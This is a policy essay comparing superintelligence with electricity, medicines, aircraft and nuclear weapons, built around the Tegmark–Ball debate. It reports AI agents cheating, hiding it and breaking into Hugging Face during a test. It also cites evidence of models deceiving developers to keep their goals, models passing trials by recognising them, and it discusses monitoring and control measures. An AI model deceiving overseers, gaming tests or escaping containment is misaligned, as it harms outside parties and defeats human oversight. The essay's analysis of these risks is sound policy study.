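# Is superintelligence an ordinary industrial risk or a category of its own?

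## What is being compared, and what a comparison can show

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. No one has shown that such a system exists, but several companies are trying to build one, and governments have started to write rules for systems that might lead to it. People arguing over those rules usually reason from a precedent. Some compare advanced AI to electricity or software, others to medicines and aircraft, and others to nuclear weapons, while some think nothing earlier is similar enough to be a guide.

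Most of these precedents came up in one podcast episode, Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (21 November 2025). The host, Liron Shapira, asked whether governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on extreme risks from technology, said yes. Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said no.

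Tegmark made two comparisons that seem to support different answers. The United States has more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence, he said. Someone has to check a restaurant's kitchen before it opens, whereas a company that had built superintelligence could release it without a check. He later called superintelligence far more dangerous than hydrogen bombs, since even the worst nuclear war would leave some survivors. Ball replied to the sandwich comparison that the restaurant probably uses computers to get its ham delivered, and that nobody regulates those computers for their part in the delivery. American law regulates the restaurant but not the general-purpose technology it relies on, meaning technology that people use across most of the economy.

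### Superintelligence, and how near it was in late 2026

Tegmark traced the idea of superintelligence to Alan Turing in 1951 and I. J. Good in the 1960s, who had in mind machines that do everything much better than people. "Everything" includes AI research and the building of robot factories, so such machines could improve and multiply without human help. Ball objected that the word has since come loose. He imagined a model that has settled most open problems in mathematics, beats every human at legal reasoning and programming, and speeds up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030, without the dangers that worry Tegmark, and he feared that a law against "superintelligence" would ban it. Under the definition used here, that model might or might not qualify. If it could not also run a laboratory or negotiate a treaty better than the best humans, it would fall short of "nearly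 every kind" of intellectual work. (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the comparison with electricity, doubt that the concept helps at all.)

By late 2026 the frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, were strong in some kinds of work and weak in others. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. Two organisations behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, certified it the next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports results that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, also published on 20 November.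 Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. METR also examined Anthropic from the inside, and its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that figure properly. By contrast, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data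 to argue that AI inside OpenAI and Google handles far shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. Nobody in this dispute claims that a system meeting the definition already exists.

### Accident, misuse and loss of control

In this debate, "dangerous" can refer to accidents, misuse or loss of control. An accident is unintended harm caused by a fault, as when a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends; Ball gave the example of someone who creates a pandemic with a model's help. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. An agent's escape from a test environment is loss of control only if engineers fail to shut the agent down. If they shut it down an hour later, the escape is an accident, possibly a grave one.

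The distinction matters for the choice of precedent because these risks differ in who or what, if anything, is working against the safeguards. When a turbine blade fails by accident, nobody is trying to evade inspection, so records of past failures are quite useful for predicting future ones. A terrorist does try to evade controls, but he needs materials and equipment that other people can monitor. In the scenario Tegmark fears, the system itself works against its overseers, and he asked listeners to think of AI as a new species rather than another internet. Food and drug regulators' long experience with accidents applies only partly to misuse, and perhaps hardly at all to loss of control.

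The two men disagree most about loss of control. Shapira asked each for the probability of doom if governments added no further rules. Ball put the probability of AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people well under 1%, perhaps at 0.01%. Tegmark put the probability of humans losing control above 90%. Those answers differ by a factor of nine thousand, though the outcomes do not match exactly and neither estimate is based on an observed frequency. Ball added that he finds many other bad outcomes from AI far more plausible and works on those.

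### The hazard and the rules

The question of whether superintelligence is an ordinary risk covers both the nature of the hazard and the rules that suit it. Tegmark thinks the hazard has no equal, and he compares it to a hydrogen bomb. Yet the rules he wants, which he illustrates with a sandwich, are familiar ones: the maker should satisfy independent experts before release, as drug companies do. Someone who heard only the bomb comparison would expect him to demand a secret state programme, while the sandwich comparison alone would make his view of the danger seem modest.

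Ball's reply was also more about rules than hazards. He predicted that an authority over something as general as AI would acquire sprawling powers, and that established industries and professions would use it to block useful systems by arguing that they eliminate jobs. This objection does not depend on his 0.01% estimate. It would still hold if the danger were as large as Tegmark believes, though it would matter much less.

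The choice of rules is largely a choice about timing. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, leaves makers free to release a product but gives them a reason to be careful. Ball described it as the first step in the usual American sequence, in which a technology spreads, injured people sue, shared standards develop from experience, and governments eventually write those standards into law. Courts and standard-setters then work from faults that have occurred. Approval before release requires a maker to satisfy an independent authority that a product is safe before selling or deploying it. This can prevent the first disaster, but officials have to act on forecasts, and a wrong forecast may keep a good product off the market or let a bad one through.

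Liability also stops covering the full harm when that harm exceeds what the maker owns. Suppose a company has assets A, and its product has a probability p of causing harm H. If H is less than A, the company expects to pay the full expected harm, p × H. If H is greater, it expects to pay only p × A. Ball mentioned a pandemic with damages of a hundred trillion dollars. A company worth one trillion would bear a hundredth of that loss, and its financial reason to prevent the pandemic would shrink in the same proportion. Tegmark remarked that if everyone died, there would be no one left to pay. Ball conceded both points and called tail risks, outcomes of low probability and very large harm, a classic case for public policy beyond liability.

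Ball still did not want the rule to apply to the model. He preferred to regulate chokepoints, scarce inputs through which a government can control a technology. His example was the synthesis of genetic material, where suppliers would have to screen orders for sequences that could make a pathogen. Such a rule applies before the harm but after the AI model's release. Screening closes one route to misuse, but Ball offered no matching chokepoint against loss of control. He thought loss of control was too unlikely, and its mechanism too poorly explained, to justify a rule.

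### How an argument from analogy works

A comparison used as an argument, and not just as rhetoric, has this form: a known case has features F and outcome G, and the new case also has F, so we should expect G in the new case. The argument is only as good as the reason to think that F brings about G. The number of shared features matters little. AI models and refrigerators both run on electricity, but nothing about the safety of AI follows from that.

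One argument holds that AI needs trials before sale because drugs do. Drugs and AI models plausibly share several features: nobody can predict all the side effects from the design, buyers cannot judge the product for themselves, and some of the damage is permanent. The argument infers that, as with drugs, having independent experts judge test results before sale would prevent enough harm to justify the cost and delay. But the shared features explain only why somebody should check the product before sale, not why checking works. Clinical trials work for other reasons: a drug has a stated use and dose, the pills in the pharmacy match the pills in the trial, and the volunteers' bodies are similar enough to the patients' for an average to be informative.

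A general AI model has no stated use in this sense, and Ball pressed this point hardest. Aviation authorities, he noted, check a plane's parts against technical standards, down to the chemistry of the turbines, but do not make the manufacturer prove that the plane will never crash. What could a maker affirm in the same way about a system that people will use for almost anything? He thought the link was weakening even for drugs, because a test that reports averages over a large population is poorly suited to a treatment fitted to one patient's cancer.

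Tegmark's answer was to start from the harms. Society names the outcomes it will not accept, such as a model that teaches terrorists to make bioweapons, and the company has to show with numbers that they are unlikely enough. This partly repairs the argument, because a list of harms can replace the missing list of uses, but the argument now also depends on whether anyone can measure those probabilities before release. The comparison with drugs therefore supports an independent examination before release reasonably well, but gives much weaker support to the belief that the examination would find the danger.

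A comparison can be useful even when it fails as a prediction. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) considers it informative to find that a policy that succeeded with nuclear technology does not suit AI.

### Fifty-five comparisons and four positions

In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2023) lists 55 comparisons used to describe AI and sorts them into five groups: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a product), how it works (an agent, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave, a successor), what people use it for (a weapon, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of existential risk). Because the groups answer different questions, one person can accept comparisons from several without contradiction.

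Maas argues that the choice of analogy for AI affects policy at every stage, from which inventions get funded to how judges interpret a statute. If legislators call AI a "product", product-safety law seems the natural way to regulate it, but that law may miss risks that arise during development, before anything is sold. In copyright cases, plaintiffs have described image generators as collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures, while others compare them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The two descriptions point to different verdicts. The effect has limits, though. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, most people recommended law-and-order responses to crime, such as tougher policing, whether they had read about it as a "beast" or as a "virus", but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more weight on public-health-style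 measures.

Maas thinks a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right when a metaphor is used to draw attention to something. But an argument from analogy can be wrong, because it ends in a prediction that can turn out false.

Most of the dispute over superintelligence is between four positions. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, computers and software, and society can deal with its harms as they appear, through liability, existing law and resilience (the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source). The second is that AI resembles medicines and aircraft, so its makers should have to show an independent authority that a system is safe enough before they release it. The third is that AI resembles nuclear weapons, so the response should be deterrence, international agreements and nonproliferation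 (keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states, companies or people). Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison has won out over the others in public debate. The fourth is that no precedent fits, because no earlier technology could outthink the people who were supposed to control it. Tegmark's remarks in the debate touch on the last three positions.

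## The case for treating AI like electricity, computers and software

The best-known statement of the first position is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform economies as much as electricity did, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's systems, a forecast for the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

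Many readers misunderstood the word "normal". In a sequel later that year, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they did not mean dull or predictable. Few observers foresaw that flattering chatbots would feed the delusions called "AI psychosis", while the AI-driven manipulation of elections that many had forecast did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not think that AI's abilities are about to stop growing. They found it strange that interest in their essay rose when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, because they expect AI's effects to be slow however fast the models improve. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They also decline to describe what comes after the advanced AI they sketch, since nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers.

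This makes the thesis hard to test, because if neither a breakthrough nor a disappointment should change anyone's mind, it is not obvious what should. They do give one example in a footnote to the *guide*, where they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves in a continuing cycle. They add that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

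### Why effects lag behind inventions

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often accompanied by changes to firms, habits and laws. A major invention can have almost no effect on diffusion for years.

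Electricity is the main precedent for this view. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

Early figures for AI look similar. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers produced about a quarter more per hour when using the tools. Access alone also changes little. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of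 users used them on any given day, according to the *guide*.

The lag is longer where errors can do serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complicated models fail in ways that testing misses. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

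Learning from experience is slow for the same reason. A program can teach itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and refining the software, but this took over two decades because no responsible company could put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn faster.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) finds this half of the case persuasive, though he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on safety. He noted in May that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5%. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whom AI had seemed likely to replace.

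### Effects that need no wide adoption

These figures are averages over millions of users, but for some purposes only the fastest users matter. AI research takes place inside a few companies that build the models and can use them the same day, without needing a customer's consent or a new factory. If METR's estimate of faster progress inside Anthropic is even roughly right, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms has not slowed AI research.

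Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this, arguing in the *guide* that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. That seems right about most economic benefits, because a faster laboratory does not shorten a clinical trial. But it is less reassuring about the time available to prepare. If new capabilities arrive twice as often, institutions have half as long to respond to each one.

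Harm can also come before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The *guide* holds that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. That claim does not fit this case unless "deployed" is stretched to include a company's own experiments.

Two writers nevertheless explained the break-in as an ordinary failure in a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal. They disclaim any expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of nuclear power and climate change from apocalyptic ones. They think training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured enclosure, with its commercial safeguards deliberately switched off. Human hackers had used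 many of the agents' methods for decades. The writers conclude that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that governments should worry about plausible catastrophes, such as the misuse of AI for biological weapons, before they worry about human extinction.

Their account of the causes is useful because it identifies faults that an engineer could correct. Their comparison of such episodes to test flights, which push a prototype until something breaks, is weaker. A prototype that breaks up over a desert harms no outsider, but these agents got into another company's systems. The writers also say that no commercially released model with reasonable safeguards has shown dangerous misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what people intended. Even if that is so, rules about the sale and use of AI would not have protected Hugging Face. The writers call the idea of misalignment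 incoherent because people disagree about what they want from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by defining a misaligned system more narrowly, as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. Agents that violate their instructions meet that definition, whatever other people want.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reconstruct the fear of superintelligence as a two-step argument: growing capability gives AI systems power, and power leads to a loss of control. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People who hold this fear tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make even a very powerful system act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop this from giving AI systems more power. A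 program that can design any molecule, for example, has little power without money or an account with a chemical supplier.

They argue that accumulated knowledge and tools have made modern humans vastly more powerful than their distant ancestors, though their bodies and brains are much the same. AI is one of those tools, so they conclude that it is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people working with AI.

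That is nearly true by definition. If the comparison is with a person using an AI system, every improvement in the system also counts as an improvement on the human side, even when the person has nothing left to add. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has happened in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They attribute this to speed and expect few important tasks to be like chess.

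Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could fail. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events, and that it will not outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected for forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans have reached the maximum. In the *guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of politics is unpredictable and that a well-trained team with modest tools already achieves nearly all the accuracy possible, so their argument does not depend on biology. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, by mid-2026 language models had passed the median member of the public but not the best human forecasters, whom they would match by mid-2027 on the institute's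 trend line. The forecasting prediction will have failed if models go on to outperform trained teams by a wide margin.

The distinction between capability and power does not depend on either prediction. People decide what access to grant an AI, but some capabilities provide access on their own. An agent that can find a flaw in a server may gain power that nobody gave it, which is roughly what the agents at Hugging Face did.

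### Control by many means

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on techniques between leaving all safety decisions to a well-aligned model and having a person approve every action to stop capability from turning into power. Auditors can examine a system before and during its use. Monitoring software can call in a person when the system behaves in ways its operators don't expect, and a circuit breaker can halt operations at a set threshold. Under the cybersecurity principle of "least privilege", a program receives only the access its task needs. In the *guide*, they write that control without alignment does not even seem particularly hard.

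Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to use these methods mainly out of self-interest, with regulation where self-interest falls short. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also describe a case where this mechanism failed. Social media companies arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms, competition from TikTok added to the pressure, and regulators were slow to act. It is fairly easy to tell when a car caused a crash, but researchers still dispute which social problems recommendation algorithms cause. The harms of a technology that is normal in their sense can therefore go uncorrected for many years.

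In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They argue that a system must prove itself on minor decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones, and that a system that interpreted commands absurdly literally would fail early. But a system that behaved well only while on trial would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor know this, and regard deception as an engineering problem where defenders have advantages, including the ability to inspect the system's internals.

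### Misuse and extraordinary intervention

Thompson objects that AI is abnormal. He argues that every general-purpose technology creates new dangers, but that even AI's developers do not know what a model will turn out to be able to do, and past patterns are a poor guide to that. He therefore sees a case for extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan, who describe his argument in a 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, complain that he never specifies the restrictions he has in mind.

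The unpredictability of AI capabilities supports both sides of the argument. If nobody can foresee the next dangerous capability, officials will struggle to write a test for it, and defences that work against any attacker become more valuable. But those defences take years to build, and an unforeseen capability would not leave that much time.

In the same reply, Kapoor and Narayanan propose three criteria for judging how extraordinary an intervention is. It is more extraordinary if it is precautionary, restricting activity because of harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen, particularly when a less restrictive alternative exists. It is also more extraordinary if it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government restricts a toolmaker because criminals might use the tool, or if it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency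 declaration. The more of these criteria a measure meets, the stronger the justification it needs.

Kapoor and Narayanan's historical example is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. By the time the bill passed, it covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. They see a similar pattern in the failed attempt to restrict encryption software.

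The criteria suit misuse, which was Thompson's main subject, better than loss of control. A law requiring a laboratory to show that it could shut down its own system before releasing it would meet only one of the three. It would be precautionary, but the burden would fall on the company whose system might escape, and the law would have gone through the normal process. A law requiring suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA would arguably meet two, because it anticipates harm and burdens firms that are not the terrorist, yet Kapoor and Narayanan favour such screening. A simple count therefore does not separate the measures they favour from those they oppose, though they could answer that screening restricts far less, and they do describe the criteria as a spectrum.

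Their alternative is resilience. For cybersecurity, they want experts to use AI to probe the defences of hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies, as technology companies already do with their own. They would also extend bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) beyond those companies' products. Against biological attack, they propose better screening of orders, tracking of dangerous materials and AI tools that assess new compounds. They would also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous substances with AI's help, to find the gaps before a terrorist does. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. They argue that restrictions on models would give a few months at most before others caught up.

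Kapoor and Narayanan's case on misuse rests on the balance between attack and defence, meaning which side gains more from a given capability. Their argument from slow adoption doesn't apply here because, as they acknowledge, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than people at this for years and are free to download, yet they became mainly a defensive tool because defenders could run them on systems to which they had deeper access. The transition was still rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

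Slow adoption is also a problem for defenders. A criminal can use a new model on the day it appears, while a hospital has to find money, hire staff and update old equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of organisational change to take years or decades. The more right they are about slow adoption, the longer the weakest targets will stay exposed. Defending against biological attacks is harder still, because no one can patch a human body like a server, and much depends on stopping the attacker from obtaining materials.

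Kapoor and Narayanan admit that many such systems will be at real risk and that temporary limits on access might help. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the American federal government does badly. They see this as a reason to repair ordinary policymaking, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that the defences will be ready. They warn that a government that neglects these defences may be forced into the extraordinary measures they oppose.

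### Rules that follow experience

One can hold this position without being a sceptic about AI. Dean Ball favours similar rules but expects much faster progress. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at over 80%, perhaps 90%. He doubts only that it would be nearly omnipotent, because some problems require access to the physical world and replacing machinery takes time.

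Ball prefers courts first, industry standards next and statutes last because so little is known about future systems. He gives the example of a model that learns new skills on the job. Engineers might achieve this by giving it an enormous working memory, in which case the rules need not change much. Or the model might permanently rewrite itself as it learns, which would create quite different risks. A law written now would have to assume one of these designs, and Ball expects that it would stay on the books even if the assumption proved wrong. He makes an exception for well-defined threats. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so governments were right to prepare new standards in advance, and he thinks parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity should be handled the same way.

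He changes his mind as evidence arrives. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, partly because he thought its liability provisions were premature. OpenAI then released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which convinced him that superhuman programming and mathematics were close. The next year he supported SB 53, the bill's milder successor. He is also fairly attracted to a scheme in which competing private bodies would audit the AI labs and the government would audit the auditors, so that no single agency would hold the broad powers he fears.

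His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a government that waits for clarity may act too late, and that making rules early would leave time to learn from their flaws. Ball replied that democratic government is reactive by nature and mostly should be. But he accepts that AI companies have a duty to reduce well-known risks of misuse.

Ball's own timetable poses a difficulty for this position. He told 80,000 Hours that general superintelligence was likely in five to ten years, or a little longer. In Shapira's debate, he said he expected standards for general AI models to emerge over the next decade or more, and when Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, he said maybe. Ball accepts that possibility because he thinks a model is very unlikely to turn on humanity. Someone who shares his forecast of progress but is less confident that models won't turn on humanity has little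 reason to accept standards arriving after superintelligence.

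## The case for approval before release, as for medicines and aircraft

If safety standards might arrive after superintelligence, one remedy is to forbid the release of a system until someone independent has judged it safe. Tegmark calls this an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines for sale. The company carries the burden of proof. It gives quantitative evidence of a model's harms and benefits to experts who have no money at stake, and it may release the model only if they conclude that the benefits are larger.

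Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the comparison with aircraft. He wants mandatory testing and a government that can block or reverse the release of a model that fails (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

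Tegmark thinks that a list of unacceptable outcomes, such as help with bioweapons, would spare legislators from having to define superintelligence, which was Ball's main worry about a ban. He illustrated the point with thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused birth defects. A rule against medicines that cause missing limbs would not have caught the next drug, which might damage kidneys, so regulators demand a trial that measures all the side effects. But this argument counts against relying on a list. A clinical trial can reveal harms that nobody had thought of, because doctors record any symptom a volunteer develops, while a test for help with bioweapons can detect only that one harm.

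The proposal also combines two tests that can give different results. Under the medical test, experts approve a model if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Under the list test, they approve it only if the probability of every listed outcome is below some limit. Suppose a model would cure several cancers but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently escaping human control. It might pass the medical test, depending on how much harm the experts assign to that loss of control, but it would fail the list test under any limit stricter than one in a thousand.

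Tegmark has asked for different standards at different times. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), he told a US Senate forum that nobody should receive a licence even to develop "uncontrollable AI" until we can be "absolutely certain" that adequate safeguards exist. In the debate with Ball, he said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that the model will not overthrow the US government.

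### The sandwich comparison

Tegmark remarked that America has more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence. He was right on the point that mattered to him, which was that no American law in November 2025 required a company to get permission before releasing a general AI model, however capable. AI companies were still subject to other laws. Ball pointed out that some people had already sued over harm from chatbots and that California had passed SB 53. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state, but the act is a transparency law and does not require approval before release.

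US practice moved closer to approval before release in June 2026. President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. His administration then revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball called this a licensing system in all but name and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

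Yet in October the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* said that the United States still had no licensing, no required independent testing and no legal authority to halt frontier AI. The two accounts are compatible because the government had shown that it could stop a release, but Congress had not passed a law setting out when it should.

### One model's path to approval

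*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval of frontier AI, adapts the procedure that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses for new types of aircraft. Suppose a company wants to build a general model that will write software, plan experiments and answer questions from the public. If the planned training run exceeded a set amount of computation, the company would have to approach a regulator before training began. It would describe the model, the timetable, its security measures and the abilities it expected the model to develop during training. The company could start training once the regulator was satisfied.

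During training, the regulator lists the requirements for the finished model, and the company plans experiments to test whether the model meets each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating how the company may deploy it and which safeguards must stay in place.

A company would find it fairly easy to show that its model is hard to steal, by opening its security arrangements to inspection and letting government hackers attack them. Showing that the model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon is harder. The company can pay people to try to extract dangerous instructions. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 30,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, so a million attempts by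 real users might succeed a hundred times. The calculation also assumes that the testers are as inventive as the attackers.

The company's claim that it can keep the model under control would have the weakest support. The model might obey every shutdown command in a simulation because it had recognised the simulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite preliminary evidence that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, and add that researchers disagree about how well such experiments predict behaviour in ordinary use. *Certified Safe* says that demonstrating safety is perhaps the most troubling part of the scheme. The regulator may be unable to list every requirement, and the company may be unable to show by experiment that the model meets each one.

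Tegmark wants independent experts to judge this evidence, but they are scarce. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing power. A panel with no financial interest in the model may therefore understand it less well than the people presenting it.

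When there is this little evidence, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Tegmark's rule would keep the imagined model in the laboratory because its maker cannot show that it is controllable, while Ball's preferred rules would let the company release it because nobody can show that it isn't. If no experiment could ever determine whether such models are controllable, Tegmark's approval system would in effect ban them.

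### What Ball thinks would go wrong

Ball wants to reform the FDA deeply but did not say he would abolish it. He doubts that approval before release would work for AI. He pointed out that regulators certify positive statements about a plane's parts, not that it will never crash. Tegmark replied that the government can set an overall target, such as average flight hours before a failure, and let the company choose how to reach it. If a drug company cannot show that an antibiotic containing lead is safe, it will look for a version without lead.

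Tegmark has the stronger logical argument, because "the failure rate is below this limit" is a positive statement that a company can offer evidence for. Aircraft makers can estimate failure rates from long records of how turbines and other parts behave, but nobody has comparable records for the inside of a language model. Ball's objection therefore still holds as a point about evidence.

Ball expects a regulator's remit to be either very narrow or, more probably, enormous, since a general system has no single intended use to test. He and Tegmark were closer on the narrow version than they sounded. Ball imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote on one question before each release, whether the model was likely to take over the world. He would not support that law, but its results would not worry him, because he expects all nine justices to answer no. Tegmark would be happy to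 start with almost the same single requirement, but the two differ on whether more would follow.

Ball expects threatened industries and professions to add job losses to the list. Tegmark accepted that people support restrictions for very different reasons, but answered that whether to have standards is a separate question from what to put on the list.

His own political strategy makes the two hard to separate. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (reproduced on openparliament.ca), he advised legislators to start with child safety because it is "winnable", then add bioweapons and the overthrow of governments once the precedent exists. A threatened profession could use the same procedure to add job losses.

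AI companies might capture the regulator too. Lawfare, discussing a self-regulatory body for the industry, treats capture and stifling rules as risks of every regulatory scheme and expects careful design to limit both. Ball's deeper fear is a society in which a small group controls AI, a class of people lives off legal privileges, and people in a large underclass have little power over their lives. He thinks licensing would make such a society substantially more likely.

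AI policy already has an example of his warning that early rules lock in early assumptions. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and *Certified Safe*, published that August, suggests a similar threshold. In September, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and the much smaller o1-mini. The small model could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. They also point out that a legislature would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the computing used to generate artificial training data, and any learning after release. *Certified Safe* does list the threshold among the scheme's weak points and recommends research into a better filter.

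Tegmark replied in the debate that learning from mistakes suited cars and fire, but does not suit a technology where one mistake is too many. That is a reason to act early, but it does not show that an early rule will cover the right models. He gave a more direct answer in his 2023 statement, arguing that waiting can also lead to bad rules. He said that weak oversight allowed the Three Mile Island accident, and that the public reaction then held back American nuclear power for decades.

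### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large AI developers rather than to individual models. They argue that once a medicine has left the factory, its maker can rarely make it more dangerous, so a regulator can judge the product itself. But a failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators watch the bank continuously. Frontier AI seems to them more like banking, because developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to subvert them. Rules about models would also not cover cases where a company let a rival state steal its algorithms, failed to notice a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolished its safety procedures.

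Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research towards general AI. Spending is easier to track than a model's abilities, and a high threshold exempts small firms. It also avoids a problem that AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* raises, which is that looser definitions could classify Walmart as an AI company.

The sandwich comparison fits this scheme better than it fits an FDA for AI. An inspector checks the kitchen before the restaurant opens but does not approve each sandwich. Ball himself said in the debate that America generally succeeds when it regulates the restaurant.

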